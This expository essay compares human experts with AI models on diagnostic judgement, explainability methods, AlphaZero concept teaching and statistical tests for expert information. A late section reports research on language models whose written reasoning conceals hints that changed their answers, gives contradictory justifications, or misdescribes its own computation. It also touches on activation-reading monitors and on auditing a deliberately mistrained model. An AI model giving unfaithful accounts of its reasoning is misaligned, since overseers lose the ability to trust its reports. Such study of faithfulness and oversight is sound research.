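Other studies have similar findings. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on unusual images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) finds that networks reading charts resemble one another more than they resemble people. If that is generally true, a second network would be a poor substitute for a human second reader. But the study of decision variable correlation, which compared networks with recordings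 from monkeys' brains, found that networks were about as consistent with each other (0.23) as the monkeys were (0.22). It attributes the very high values between networks in earlier work to biases in how the networks turned what they detected into a decision.

Models therefore tend to make different errors from people, although the best ones come close on some tasks. A model's similarity to people on one task also only weakly predicts its similarity on another. In Athreya and Malladi's study, the correlations between the models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. These tasks use silhouettes, charts and ordinary photographs, which people can interpret without professional training, so the values for radiologists could be quite different.

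### Why different errors help and hinder

In the example with a κ of 0.125, the radiologist and the program are both wrong on only six of 100 cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right on the other 94. If κ were 1, they would be wrong on the same 20 cases, and no way of choosing between them could get more than 80 right. Combining two judges can therefore help more when their errors differ, provided that both are reasonably accurate. A program that guessed would also have a κ close to zero but would be of little use.

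To gain from combining the two judges, a clinic needs some sign of which one is right in a particular case. They disagree on 28 cases. If the clinic tossed a coin each time, it would get about 14 of those right. With the 66 cases where both are right, that makes about 80, no better than either judge alone.

Signs that another judge is likely to be wrong are harder to find when the two judges fail for different reasons. A radiologist knows that dense tissue can hide a tumour, so she can tell when a colleague is likely to miss one. But her experience of reading images would not lead her to expect that a pen mark could make a neural network classify a mole as a melanoma.

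Models also have trouble predicting human errors. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models how a person would answer under particular viewing conditions, such as seeing a picture for only 80 milliseconds. The instruction changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers but brought them no closer to people's actual answers. People's accuracy varied by 14 percentage points between the conditions, whereas the models' predictions varied by at most three.

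### One cause behind many answers

Two judges who make identical errors may still know different things. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a criterion for tacit knowledge that depends on what happens inside the system. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this criterion to language models.

Davies wanted to distinguish having tacit knowledge of a rule from merely behaving in line with it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may give answers that fit the rules "pointed ears mean a cat" and "slit pupils mean a cat" equally well. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" behind all the answers that follow the rule's pattern. The rule need not be written down anywhere inside the system.

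Budding illustrates this with two networks that both answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. One has memorised the answer to each question separately, while the other uses the same internal structure to answer them all. The two give identical answers, but changing one memorised link in the first network would affect only one answer, while changing the shared structure in the second would change all its answers about the tower. The same test could apply to a mammography network that gives high scores to 50 images with ragged edges. If engineers disabled one part of it and those 50 scores fell while the others stayed the same, the network would have tacit knowledge that ragged edges suggest cancer.

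This sense of "tacit" is narrower than the one Polanyi used, because it requires a particular kind of cause and not just a skill that someone cannot fully state. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet it, for the following reason:

1. A single mechanism can handle every input of one kind only if those inputs share some property that sets it off.
2. In a network, each input is a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for a word changes with its context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee".
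3. The inputs therefore have no property in common, and nothing guarantees that the same mechanism handles them all.

Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. If similar lists lead to the same processing, the model can have a common cause even when the patterns that trigger it differ.

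Her main evidence comes from 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer answered a question correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which part brought the right answer back. Next, they altered the weights in one such part so that the model would say, for example, that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. Its answers to rewordings of the question usually changed too, while most unrelated answers stayed the same.

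Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and it has a serious weakness. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place the tracing had identified. A successful edit therefore shows that changing those weights can control a family of answers, but not that they were producing the answers before. Switching off the original mechanism and seeing a whole family of answers fail would be better evidence, although a network with several mechanisms for the same job might keep giving the same answers.

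A network could meet the criterion and still not know what an expert knows. The melanoma program may well have had a single mechanism that raised the score whenever it detected ink. If so, it had tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, of a rule about ink. To show that it knows what a dermatologist knows, researchers would have to find a common cause within the program for its responses to the patterns a dermatologist responds to, such as an irregular border. Nobody has established that dermatologists meet the criterion either. They may instead compare each mole with many remembered ones, as some psychologists think people do when they sort pictures into categories.

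In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, the philosopher of science Donald Gillies (2024) accepts that networks know how to do things, since the usual test of knowing how is whether someone succeeds. But he thinks they generally lack knowledge with a rationale, meaning a theory that explains why a regularity holds and where it will fail. In an example he borrows from Leibniz, ancient peoples had always seen day follow night within 24 hours, but later travellers to the Arctic discovered that this rule fails near the poles. Astronomy explains why the rule holds in most places and why it fails there.

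The link between ink and melanoma failed in the same way once someone drew on harmless moles, and a dermatologist would have had a rationale for ignoring the ink. But a radiologist who feels uneasy about a patch and cannot say why has no rationale either. Her advantage over the network is that she can check the feeling against other things she does understand.

### Machines and social life

Some philosophers think that neural networks lack something that no test of their answers would reveal. Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, takes the success of neural networks as strong support for Polanyi, because they too build an overall judgement from many small clues. But Lowney thinks they lack a body through which to experience the clues as meaningful. Lowney may be right, but lacking a body would not make a network's cancer score any less accurate.

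Collins makes a claim that is easier to test, that machines cannot have collective tacit knowledge, the kind that comes from living in a society, because they do not take part in social life. His 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence* applied the argument to deep learning. His own career shows how much a person can learn through conversation alone. He spent years spending time with physicists who study gravitational waves and talking to them, but never did the physics himself. When he answered technical questions about their field in writing, most of the physicists who judged the answers could not tell him from a colleague.

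Language models don't take part in a society during their initial training on text, yet they have learned much of what Collins calls collective knowledge. For example, they can apply the word "harmful" without a definition, and a support assistant can learn from old chats how to reply to customers. Nobody could have written all of these conventions down as rules. A machine can learn many of them from a large enough record of other people taking part in a society, so the strong form of Collins's claim, that a machine must take part itself to learn them, looks wrong.

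A weaker form is more plausible. Conventions change, and a record shows only the conventions of its time. Some shared standards also arise through discussion. In *TASTE*, the models failed to match a standard based on scores that the researchers had revised after talking to each other. The models had taken no part in those conversations, but engineers could let a model join the discussion, so the result doesn't show that models could never learn such a standard.

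Ink on a mole is a sign of worry only by convention. If a clinic began to mark every mole it photographed, its staff would know from the first day that ink no longer meant anyone was worried. A network trained on the old pictures would keep giving marked moles high scores until engineers retrained it. A model that accepts written instructions might need only a sentence explaining the change, but someone who knew about the change would have to write it.

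Researchers could test the weaker claim with a workplace custom that changed after a model's training ended. They would give the model and an outsider the same written records from the workplace, and compare both with people who work there. If the model did as well as the staff, taking part in the workplace would not be necessary even to keep up with changes in its customs. If the model and the outsider fell short of the staff in the same places, Collins would be right that the staff had learned something by being there that the records left out.

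## Explaining a model's judgement to an expert

A radiologist who disagrees with a program's score needs to know what in the image produced it, so she can compare that with what worries her. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) divides the tools that are supposed to help her into methods that explain a finished model and models that engineers make understandable from the start. Most explanations of neural networks are of the first kind, so someone has to check whether they are faithful to the model.

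### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that affected the score most. One method reuses the calculation that adjusts the weights in training to work out how the score would change if each point of the image became slightly brighter. The points with the largest effect get the strongest colour. Another method, RISE, hides random parts of the image many times and records the score each time. Points that were usually visible when the score was high get the strongest colour.

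Heat maps are good at exposing a shortcut that occupies a separate part of the picture. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe a program that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that many of them happened to carry. Anyone who sees the heat map highlighting the watermark knows that something is wrong. A heat map could expose reliance on surgeons' ink in the same way, if the ink is beside the mole and not on it.

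These maps are much less help when they highlight a sensible area. In another example from Longo and colleagues, a program classifies a 20-year-old as a young adult and the map highlights the teeth. The viewer can't tell whether the program responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile. Likewise, if a map highlights the patch that worries the radiologist, she can't tell whether the program responded to its edge, density or texture.

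Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced very similar maps. Those methods mostly traced the outlines of objects, and the results looked reasonable because people expect a program to use the objects in an image.

### Feature scores and the Shapley value

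When the inputs are separate measurements, such as age or lesion size, software can score how much each one contributed to the model's judgement. A method called LIME changes the input in many small ways, records the model's outputs and fits a simple formula that approximates the model near that one case. Goldberg's formulas approximated clinicians' judgements in a similar way. Both kinds of formula can predict a judgement without describing how the model or clinician reached it.

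A more principled method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a program scores lesions from 0 to 100 using only edge and density. With neither feature known, it gives its average score, 10. A ragged edge alone raises the score to 30, high density alone raises it to 20, and the two together raise it to 70. How much each feature adds depends on which one the program learns first, so the Shapley value averages over both orders:

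| Order | Ragged edge adds | High density adds |
|---|---|---|
| Edge first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Density first | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 25 |

If *v* is the score for a given set of known features, the value for the edge is ½[*v*(edge) − *v*(nothing)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(density)]. The values for the edge and the density always add up to the difference between the final score and the average score, here 60.

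The sum is exact, but the radiologist can easily misread it. A different program that added 35 points for a ragged edge and 25 for high density would have the same Shapley values for this lesion. She might therefore expect a ragged lesion of unknown density to score 45, when the actual program would give it 30. Half of the 60 points come from the combination of edge and density, and the method has split those 30 points equally between the two. If the program gives weight to ragged edges mainly in dense lesions, as a good radiologist might, the explanation does not show it.

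There is also no neutral way to leave a feature out, because the software has to put something in its place. If it fills in densities at random from other patients, it may test the program on lesions that never occur. If it fills in densities typical of ragged lesions, a feature that the program ignores can receive credit because it tends to accompany one that the program uses. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra feature, reaching more than a million for 20 features. For complicated models, the widely used package SHAP therefore usually estimates the values rather than calculating them exactly.

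Experts have not found such output very congenial. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed the research and concluded that they often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task. That is understandable if experts mostly recognise a case as familiar, as Klein's fire commanders did, because a list of contributions does not resemble anything they do. (The separate question of whether explanations improve decisions belongs to "What happens when experts see a model's predictions".)

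### Explaining with named concepts

A radiologist thinks about ragged edges, not about points of brightness. Concept methods look for her concepts inside the network. The best known, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, starts with two sets of pictures, one that shows the concept and one that does not. The computer records the activity of one layer for each picture and finds a direction that separates the two sets. The strength of the concept in a picture is then

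*v* · *z* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + …

where *z* is the list of activities and *v* is the direction. With only two units, *v* might be (0.8, 0.6). A ragged lesion with activities of 3 and 2 scores 3.6, and a smooth one with activities of 1 and 1 scores 1.4.

A network can contain such a direction without using it, because many of the differences it could detect do not affect its output. The computer therefore also calculates, for each picture of a cancer, whether a small move along *v* would raise the cancer score. If the score would rise for 90 of 100 pictures, the network seems to treat ragged edges as a sign of cancer.

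The quality of the result depends on the example pictures. If most of the pictures of ragged lesions came from an older X-ray machine, the direction may represent the machine instead of the raggedness. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which different sets of example pictures led to inconsistent conclusions. It also notes that the method assumes a concept corresponds to a straight direction, which is often but not always true. Finally, it notes that researchers still find it hard to establish that a concept caused a prediction.

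Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, build the concepts in from the start. One part of the network turns the image into scores for a fixed list of named concepts, such as "ragged edge" and "high density". Another part predicts cancer from those scores alone. A radiologist who disagrees that the edge is ragged can change that score to zero and see what happens to the prediction, which she could not do with a heat map.

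The list has the same weakness as a doctor's rubric, because it has no score for a cue that nobody put on it. A network can still use such a cue, though, because concept scores can carry information unrelated to their names, as Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021. For example, a network might give two equally ragged edges scores of 0.91 and 0.94, with the difference encoding something about texture. Its predictions would be more accurate, but the explanation would no longer be faithful, even though the radiologist would know every word in it.

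### Distinctions that have no name

Schut and colleagues criticise researchers for mostly trying to fit what machines know into what people already know. If a program uses an unfamiliar distinction, this approach will make it seem to use the nearest familiar one. The spread and skew of brightness across a mammogram might be an unfamiliar distinction of this kind, since it has no clinical term. It helped Siviengphanom and colleagues predict radiologists' first impressions. If a cancer program relied on such a pattern, a feature score might point to "density" instead, because dense tissue also changes the brightness.

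The radiologist would look for the wrong thing in the next image and be unable to discover where the real cue fails. If the program had found a valid sign of cancer that radiologists had overlooked, nobody would learn it.

Researchers disagree about how much of a network consists of such distinctions. They long thought that individual units were often impossible to interpret. A famous unit in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks with too few units pack unrelated things into the same one. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the evidence was misread. Almost no units in InceptionV1's last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% of them did after some ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged.

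Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. It is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand what happens inside image networks, but InceptionV1 learned from photographs of things that already have names. People can look at the pictures that activate a unit and see that all of them contain, say, a dog's ear. Pictures that activate a unit in a mammography network might not show anything recognisable, even to a specialist.

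One proposal is to coin new words. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary, and they showed how to add a word to a language model. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the new word, and leaves the model's weights fixed, until the model responds to the word as intended. They demonstrated one word that controlled the length of the model's answers and another that made the answers more varied.

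That gives the word a meaning for the model. People still have to learn what it means, and defining it in existing words would defeat the purpose of coining it. They would have to learn it from examples, as radiology students learn to apply the BI-RADS terms by looking at a great many lesions. The word would then be useful to colleagues discussing a case they disagreed about.

### Teaching grandmasters by example

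Schut and colleagues dispensed with the word and used only the examples. Their study, which a journal published in 2025, concerned AlphaZero, a program that became much stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers wanted to find ideas in it that chess players did not have, and they proceeded in three stages:

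1. **Extraction.** They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, the stronger being 75 rating points ahead. Such positions were likely to involve something that the program had learned late. For each one, the search supplied the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several worse ones. The computer then looked for a direction in the network's activity that distinguished the preferred continuation from the worse ones at every step.
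2. **Teachability.** They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. To count as teachable, a concept had to help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
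3. **Novelty.** They compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on as many positions from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. In one of the resulting positions, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and keep attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row, preparing to regroup its pieces on the other side.

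Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, then took the student's place. They tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then tried to solve new ones. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood its plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against the usual principles of chess.

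The result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing only four grandmasters' later scores with their earlier ones. After seeing several surprising solutions, a grandmaster might have started to look for surprising moves without learning any particular concept. The researchers controlled for this in the student network by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The same comparison with grandmasters would show how much of their improvement came from the concepts. "Novel" also has a limited meaning here, since a player may know an idea that rarely turns up in recorded games.

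The grandmasters were shown examples of the concepts but never given a statement of any of them. Schut and colleagues accept that communicating what only machines know may require new language, but say they could avoid this problem because such strong players generalise from patterns. The grandmasters' position was much like Tanaka's with her baker, except that they learned from a program and the most instructive examples had been picked out for them.

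Something similar might work in radiology. A hospital could collect the mammograms that most strongly activate a certain direction in the network, add the biopsy results, and let radiologists study them. The radiologists might learn to see what the network responds to before anyone has named it. But unlike a grandmaster, who can see every piece on the board, a radiologist may be unable to see a faint statistical pattern in brightness, however many examples she studies.

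### What language models write about their reasoning

A language model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so it may not replace maps and directions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated roughly how large the sum was, a parallel route worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens.

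Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way to add. That would resemble Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people arrive at plausible reasons for their choices. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The description of carrying the 1 is still a correct argument that the sum is 95, and a reader can check every step of it without knowing how the network reached the answer. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be a good justification. This works much less well for a diagnosis that depends on how a patch looks, because the radiologist may be unable to check whether the stated reasons are enough to support the diagnosis.

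Many current models write out their reasoning *before* they answer, so the text may be part of how they reach the answer. To test whether the text is complete, researchers add a hint to the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. A hint might be, for example, the answer that the user seemed to favour, or information hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

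The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. The rate varied more between developers than between large and small models. For hints about what the user favoured, it averaged only 53.9%. Young also cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

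Such percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, an expert who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

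Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments cannot be the real reason. Models trained to reason at length made fewer such errors, but did not avoid them entirely.

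### Where the comparison with people fails

By these measures, models look no worse than people. None of the shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings, whereas most of Young's models acknowledged the hint more than half the time. But the hint was text, so it was already in words. In that respect the models were closer to Morris and colleagues' participants, who saw a label beside every attribute. How often a model acknowledges written hints is therefore weak evidence of how it would report the influence of a texture in an X-ray.

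Morris and colleagues' participants described their own choices better than attentive observers could, whereas the model that added 36 and 59 produced a description of how people add instead of its own method. A radiologist usually gives her reasons after she has reached an opinion, but a reasoning model takes its own text as input while it works towards an answer. Researchers can cut that text short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the answer depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others.

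Researchers can also run a model twice on the same question, with and without a hint, and the first run will not affect the second. But a radiologist may recognise an altered copy of an image. Models are therefore easier to test than people, even if their explanations are no more reliable.

### Turning internal activity into text

If a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable, researchers can try to read its internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by training two copies of a language model. The first receives a list of numbers from one layer of the original model and describes it in ordinary English. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

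They measure success by the share of the variation in the numbers that the reconstruction captures. This share is 0 if the second copy always guesses the average and 1 if its reconstruction is always exact. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that the original model was reading, which already gave 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a good part of their score may come from describing what the text is about rather than what the model is doing with it.

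More direct evidence comes from a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activity mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, then turned the difference between the two descriptions back into numbers and added them to the model's activity. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme to match. The description had evidently captured some of what affected the output, but not all of it.

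The descriptions also contain made-up details. In the same example, one quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that false claims about the model's *reasoning* would be harder to spot, because there is no text to check them against. The company's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them in other ways. In a test where an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately mistrained model, the method raised the success rate from under 3% to 12–15%.

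In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team no longer concentrates on fully explaining how networks work, which has proved difficult. Methods for turning a network's internal activity into text are making progress, and Anthropic now bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on them. Lindsey does not consider these methods reliable enough to be the main defence against unsafe behaviour, but they are becoming more necessary because new models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

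None of this transfers easily to a mammography program, which cannot describe its activity in words. Engineers would have to connect it to a language model, and the description would still be limited to existing words. A distinction that has no name could be part of the 20% to 40% of the variation that the descriptions do not capture.

### Is it a double standard to ask for reasons?

Some philosophers think it is unfair to demand such explanations. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. They rely on both drugs because trials showed benefits. London thinks doctors should likewise judge a diagnostic program by carefully testing its accuracy, and that a rule favouring explainable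 programs over more accurate ones could harm patients.

In the same year, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that demanding to see a program's inner workings holds it to a standard that no human decision-maker meets. Nobody asks a judge or a doctor to describe the activity in their brains. We accept reasons based on what they believed and wanted, although those reasons may be incomplete or wrong. Holzinger and colleagues still consider explainable AI urgently necessary in medicine, although they also observe that medical experts often cannot explain their decisions.

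The evidence on verbal reports supports Zerilli and colleagues' premise. The radiologist who found a spot "so oval" would fail a strict test of explanation, yet hospitals let her work. But Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations justify asking more of algorithms than of people. There are at least two reasons to agree with them in medicine. A fault in a program affects every hospital that uses it, while a radiologist's peculiar habit affects only her own patients. A program's errors, like the melanoma program's response to ink, are also harder for doctors to foresee than a colleague's.

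Holzinger and colleagues mention an example, from work by Rich Caruana and others, that is a problem for London's view. Models trained on hospital records to predict which patients would die of pneumonia learned that asthma *lowered* the risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals had treated asthma patients with pneumonia as emergencies and given them intensive care. A program that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed its accuracy. Doctors found the problem because one of the models was readable, and Caruana and colleagues later built readable models that were about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

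Reading the model revealed the danger before the program harmed anyone. London could answer that a trial of the program in actual use would also have revealed it, just as drug trials do, but the trial would have done so by harming some of the patients. The argument for reading the model depends on the explanation being faithful. A heat map that stays much the same when every weight is replaced, or a fluent paragraph about carrying the 1, would not have exposed the asthma rule.

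London's position is strongest where someone eventually learns the right answer, as happens when a biopsy follows a mammogram. A hospital can then measure how often an unexplained score or an unexplained feeling is right. But there may never be an outcome to check when someone chooses between two research proposals, or judges that a reply has the wrong tone for a frightened man. People can then only compare reasons, and a person or machine with none gives the others little basis for assessing the judgement.

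## Testing whether an expert knows something the model does not

If the outcomes eventually become known, researchers can test whether an expert's judgement adds anything to a model without asking her for reasons. For each case, they need the model's inputs, her judgement and the outcome. They then check whether her judgement contains residual information, which is information about the outcome beyond what the model can extract from its inputs.

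*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether an expert uses information that is missing from the model's inputs. The expert's accuracy cannot settle this question, because an expert who is less accurate than the model may still add information. The lens model's *C* cannot settle it either, because it does not separate unrecorded cues from unusual combinations of recorded ones.

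### Swapping predictions between matched cases

Alur and colleagues' test works as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases in which the model's inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the expert's two predictions but leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the altered data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000. The *p*-value is roughly the share of altered data sets that contain fewer errors than the real one, with a coin toss to settle each tie.

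If the expert's predictions depended only on the inputs and some inconsistency in her judgement, two patients with identical inputs could just as easily have received each other's predictions. Swapping their predictions would then remove errors as often as it added them. If swapping mostly adds errors, she must have used information that distinguishes the patients and is missing from the inputs.

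Suppose two patients have the same record. A doctor admits the first, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the second, who recovers. Swapping her decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. If she had instead sent home the first and admitted the second, swapping would correct two errors. If both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome, swapping would not change the number of errors.

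The doctor does not have to explain anything. The researchers also do not have to choose a particular model to compare her with, because if the inputs in each pair are exactly the same, no model that uses only those inputs could tell the patients apart.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. An emergency doctor decided whether to admit each patient. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine items, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of going home. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

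| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Both rules based on the score made a larger share of correct decisions than the doctors, who were evidently trying not to send a seriously ill patient home. But the swap test shows that the doctors had information that the score did not include. In 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine items, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had no extra information, swapping would have been equally likely to add or remove errors in each of those 44 pairs, and a split at least this favourable to the doctors would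 occur by chance about once in 18 billion tries.

The test does not identify what information the expert has and the model lacks. One possibility is whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The score does not include this, and hospital records may not either, but a doctor can ask about it.

The result is less conclusive than the odds suggest, because the score sorts measurements into bands, and patients were treated as identical if their measurements fell into the same bands. A doctor who saw the exact haemoglobin level could tell some of these patients apart, but so could a model trained on exact levels.

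The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. Admitted patients may be more likely to have an urgent procedure, and a patient who was sent home and then went to a hospital in another group would have been counted as healthy. Both effects would make the doctors look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on procedures, which reduces the first problem but does not remove it.

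### Cases that no model can tell apart

The swap test works poorly for images because no two X-rays are identical. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) replaces identical cases with groups whose members no model in a chosen class can tell apart. The class might be eight particular neural networks, or every decision tree up to a certain size.

Their definition uses covariance, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if the two tend to rise together. Let *Y* be the outcome (1 or 0) and *f*(*X*) a model's output. A group is indistinguishable if, within it,

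|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α

for every model *f* in the class, where α is a small number. The model's output may say a lot about which group a case belongs to, but it says almost nothing more about the outcome once the group is known.

With a few models, researchers can form such groups by putting cases together when each model gives them nearly the same output. With a large class of models, an algorithm builds a combined prediction and refines it until no model in the class can noticeably improve it among cases with similar predictions. Each set of cases with similar combined predictions then forms a group.

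Let Ŷ be the expert's prediction, between 0 and 1. The theorem says that in each group, the best straight-line formula based on her prediction, γ + βŶ, satisfies

*E*[(*Y* − γ − βŶ)²] + 4·Cov(*Y*, Ŷ)² ≤ *E*[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] + 2α

for every model in the class, where *E* means the average over the group. In other words, using the expert's judgement cuts the squared error by at least 4·Cov(*Y*, Ŷ)², up to an approximation error of 2α. The proof has three steps:

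1. Because the models cannot tell the cases apart, none of them can beat a constant prediction, the group's average outcome, by more than 2α.
2. Fitting a straight line to the expert's predictions reduces the error of that constant prediction by Cov(*Y*, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ.
3. Numbers between 0 and 1 never have a variance above 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4·Cov(*Y*, Ŷ)².

Suppose a model gives 200 scans a score of 0.5. An expert calls 100 of them positive, and 70 of those show the disease. She calls the other 100 negative, and 30 of those show the disease. *Y* and Ŷ both average 0.5. Both equal 1 for 70 of the 200 scans, so their product averages 0.35, and the covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. The theorem guarantees a reduction of at least 4 × 0.10² = 0.04.

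A direct calculation confirms this. The model's score is off by 0.5 for every scan, so its squared error is 0.25. A formula that uses the expert's verdict predicts 0.7 for the scans she calls positive and 0.3 for the rest. Its squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The gain of 0.04 equals the guaranteed minimum because she calls exactly half of the scans positive, which gives her predictions the largest possible variance.

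The formula does not simply replace the score with her answers. If the clinic did that, counting "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0, she would be wrong about 60 of the 200 scans and the squared error would rise to 0.30.

### Eight models and three radiologists

Alur and colleagues applied the method to eight leading networks from a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 images. They took the majority opinion of five radiologists as the correct answer and compared the networks with three other radiologists, who did no better overall than the networks.

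In 148 of the 500 images (29.6%), all eight networks gave a positive answer, so their answers could not separate patients with the condition from those without it. The radiologists could do so to some extent. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Reader | Called positive, of 106 with the condition | Called negative, of 42 without it | Correct, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each network | 106 | 0 | 106 |
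| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Someone who guessed would clear about the same share of patients with the condition as without it. The first radiologist cleared 43% of those without it and only 16% of those with it, so the verdicts carried information. But the number of correct answers barely changed, because 17 of the 35 patients this radiologist cleared had the condition. A "no" lowered the probability of the condition from 72% to 49%, which is useful to know but gives little reason to overrule eight networks.

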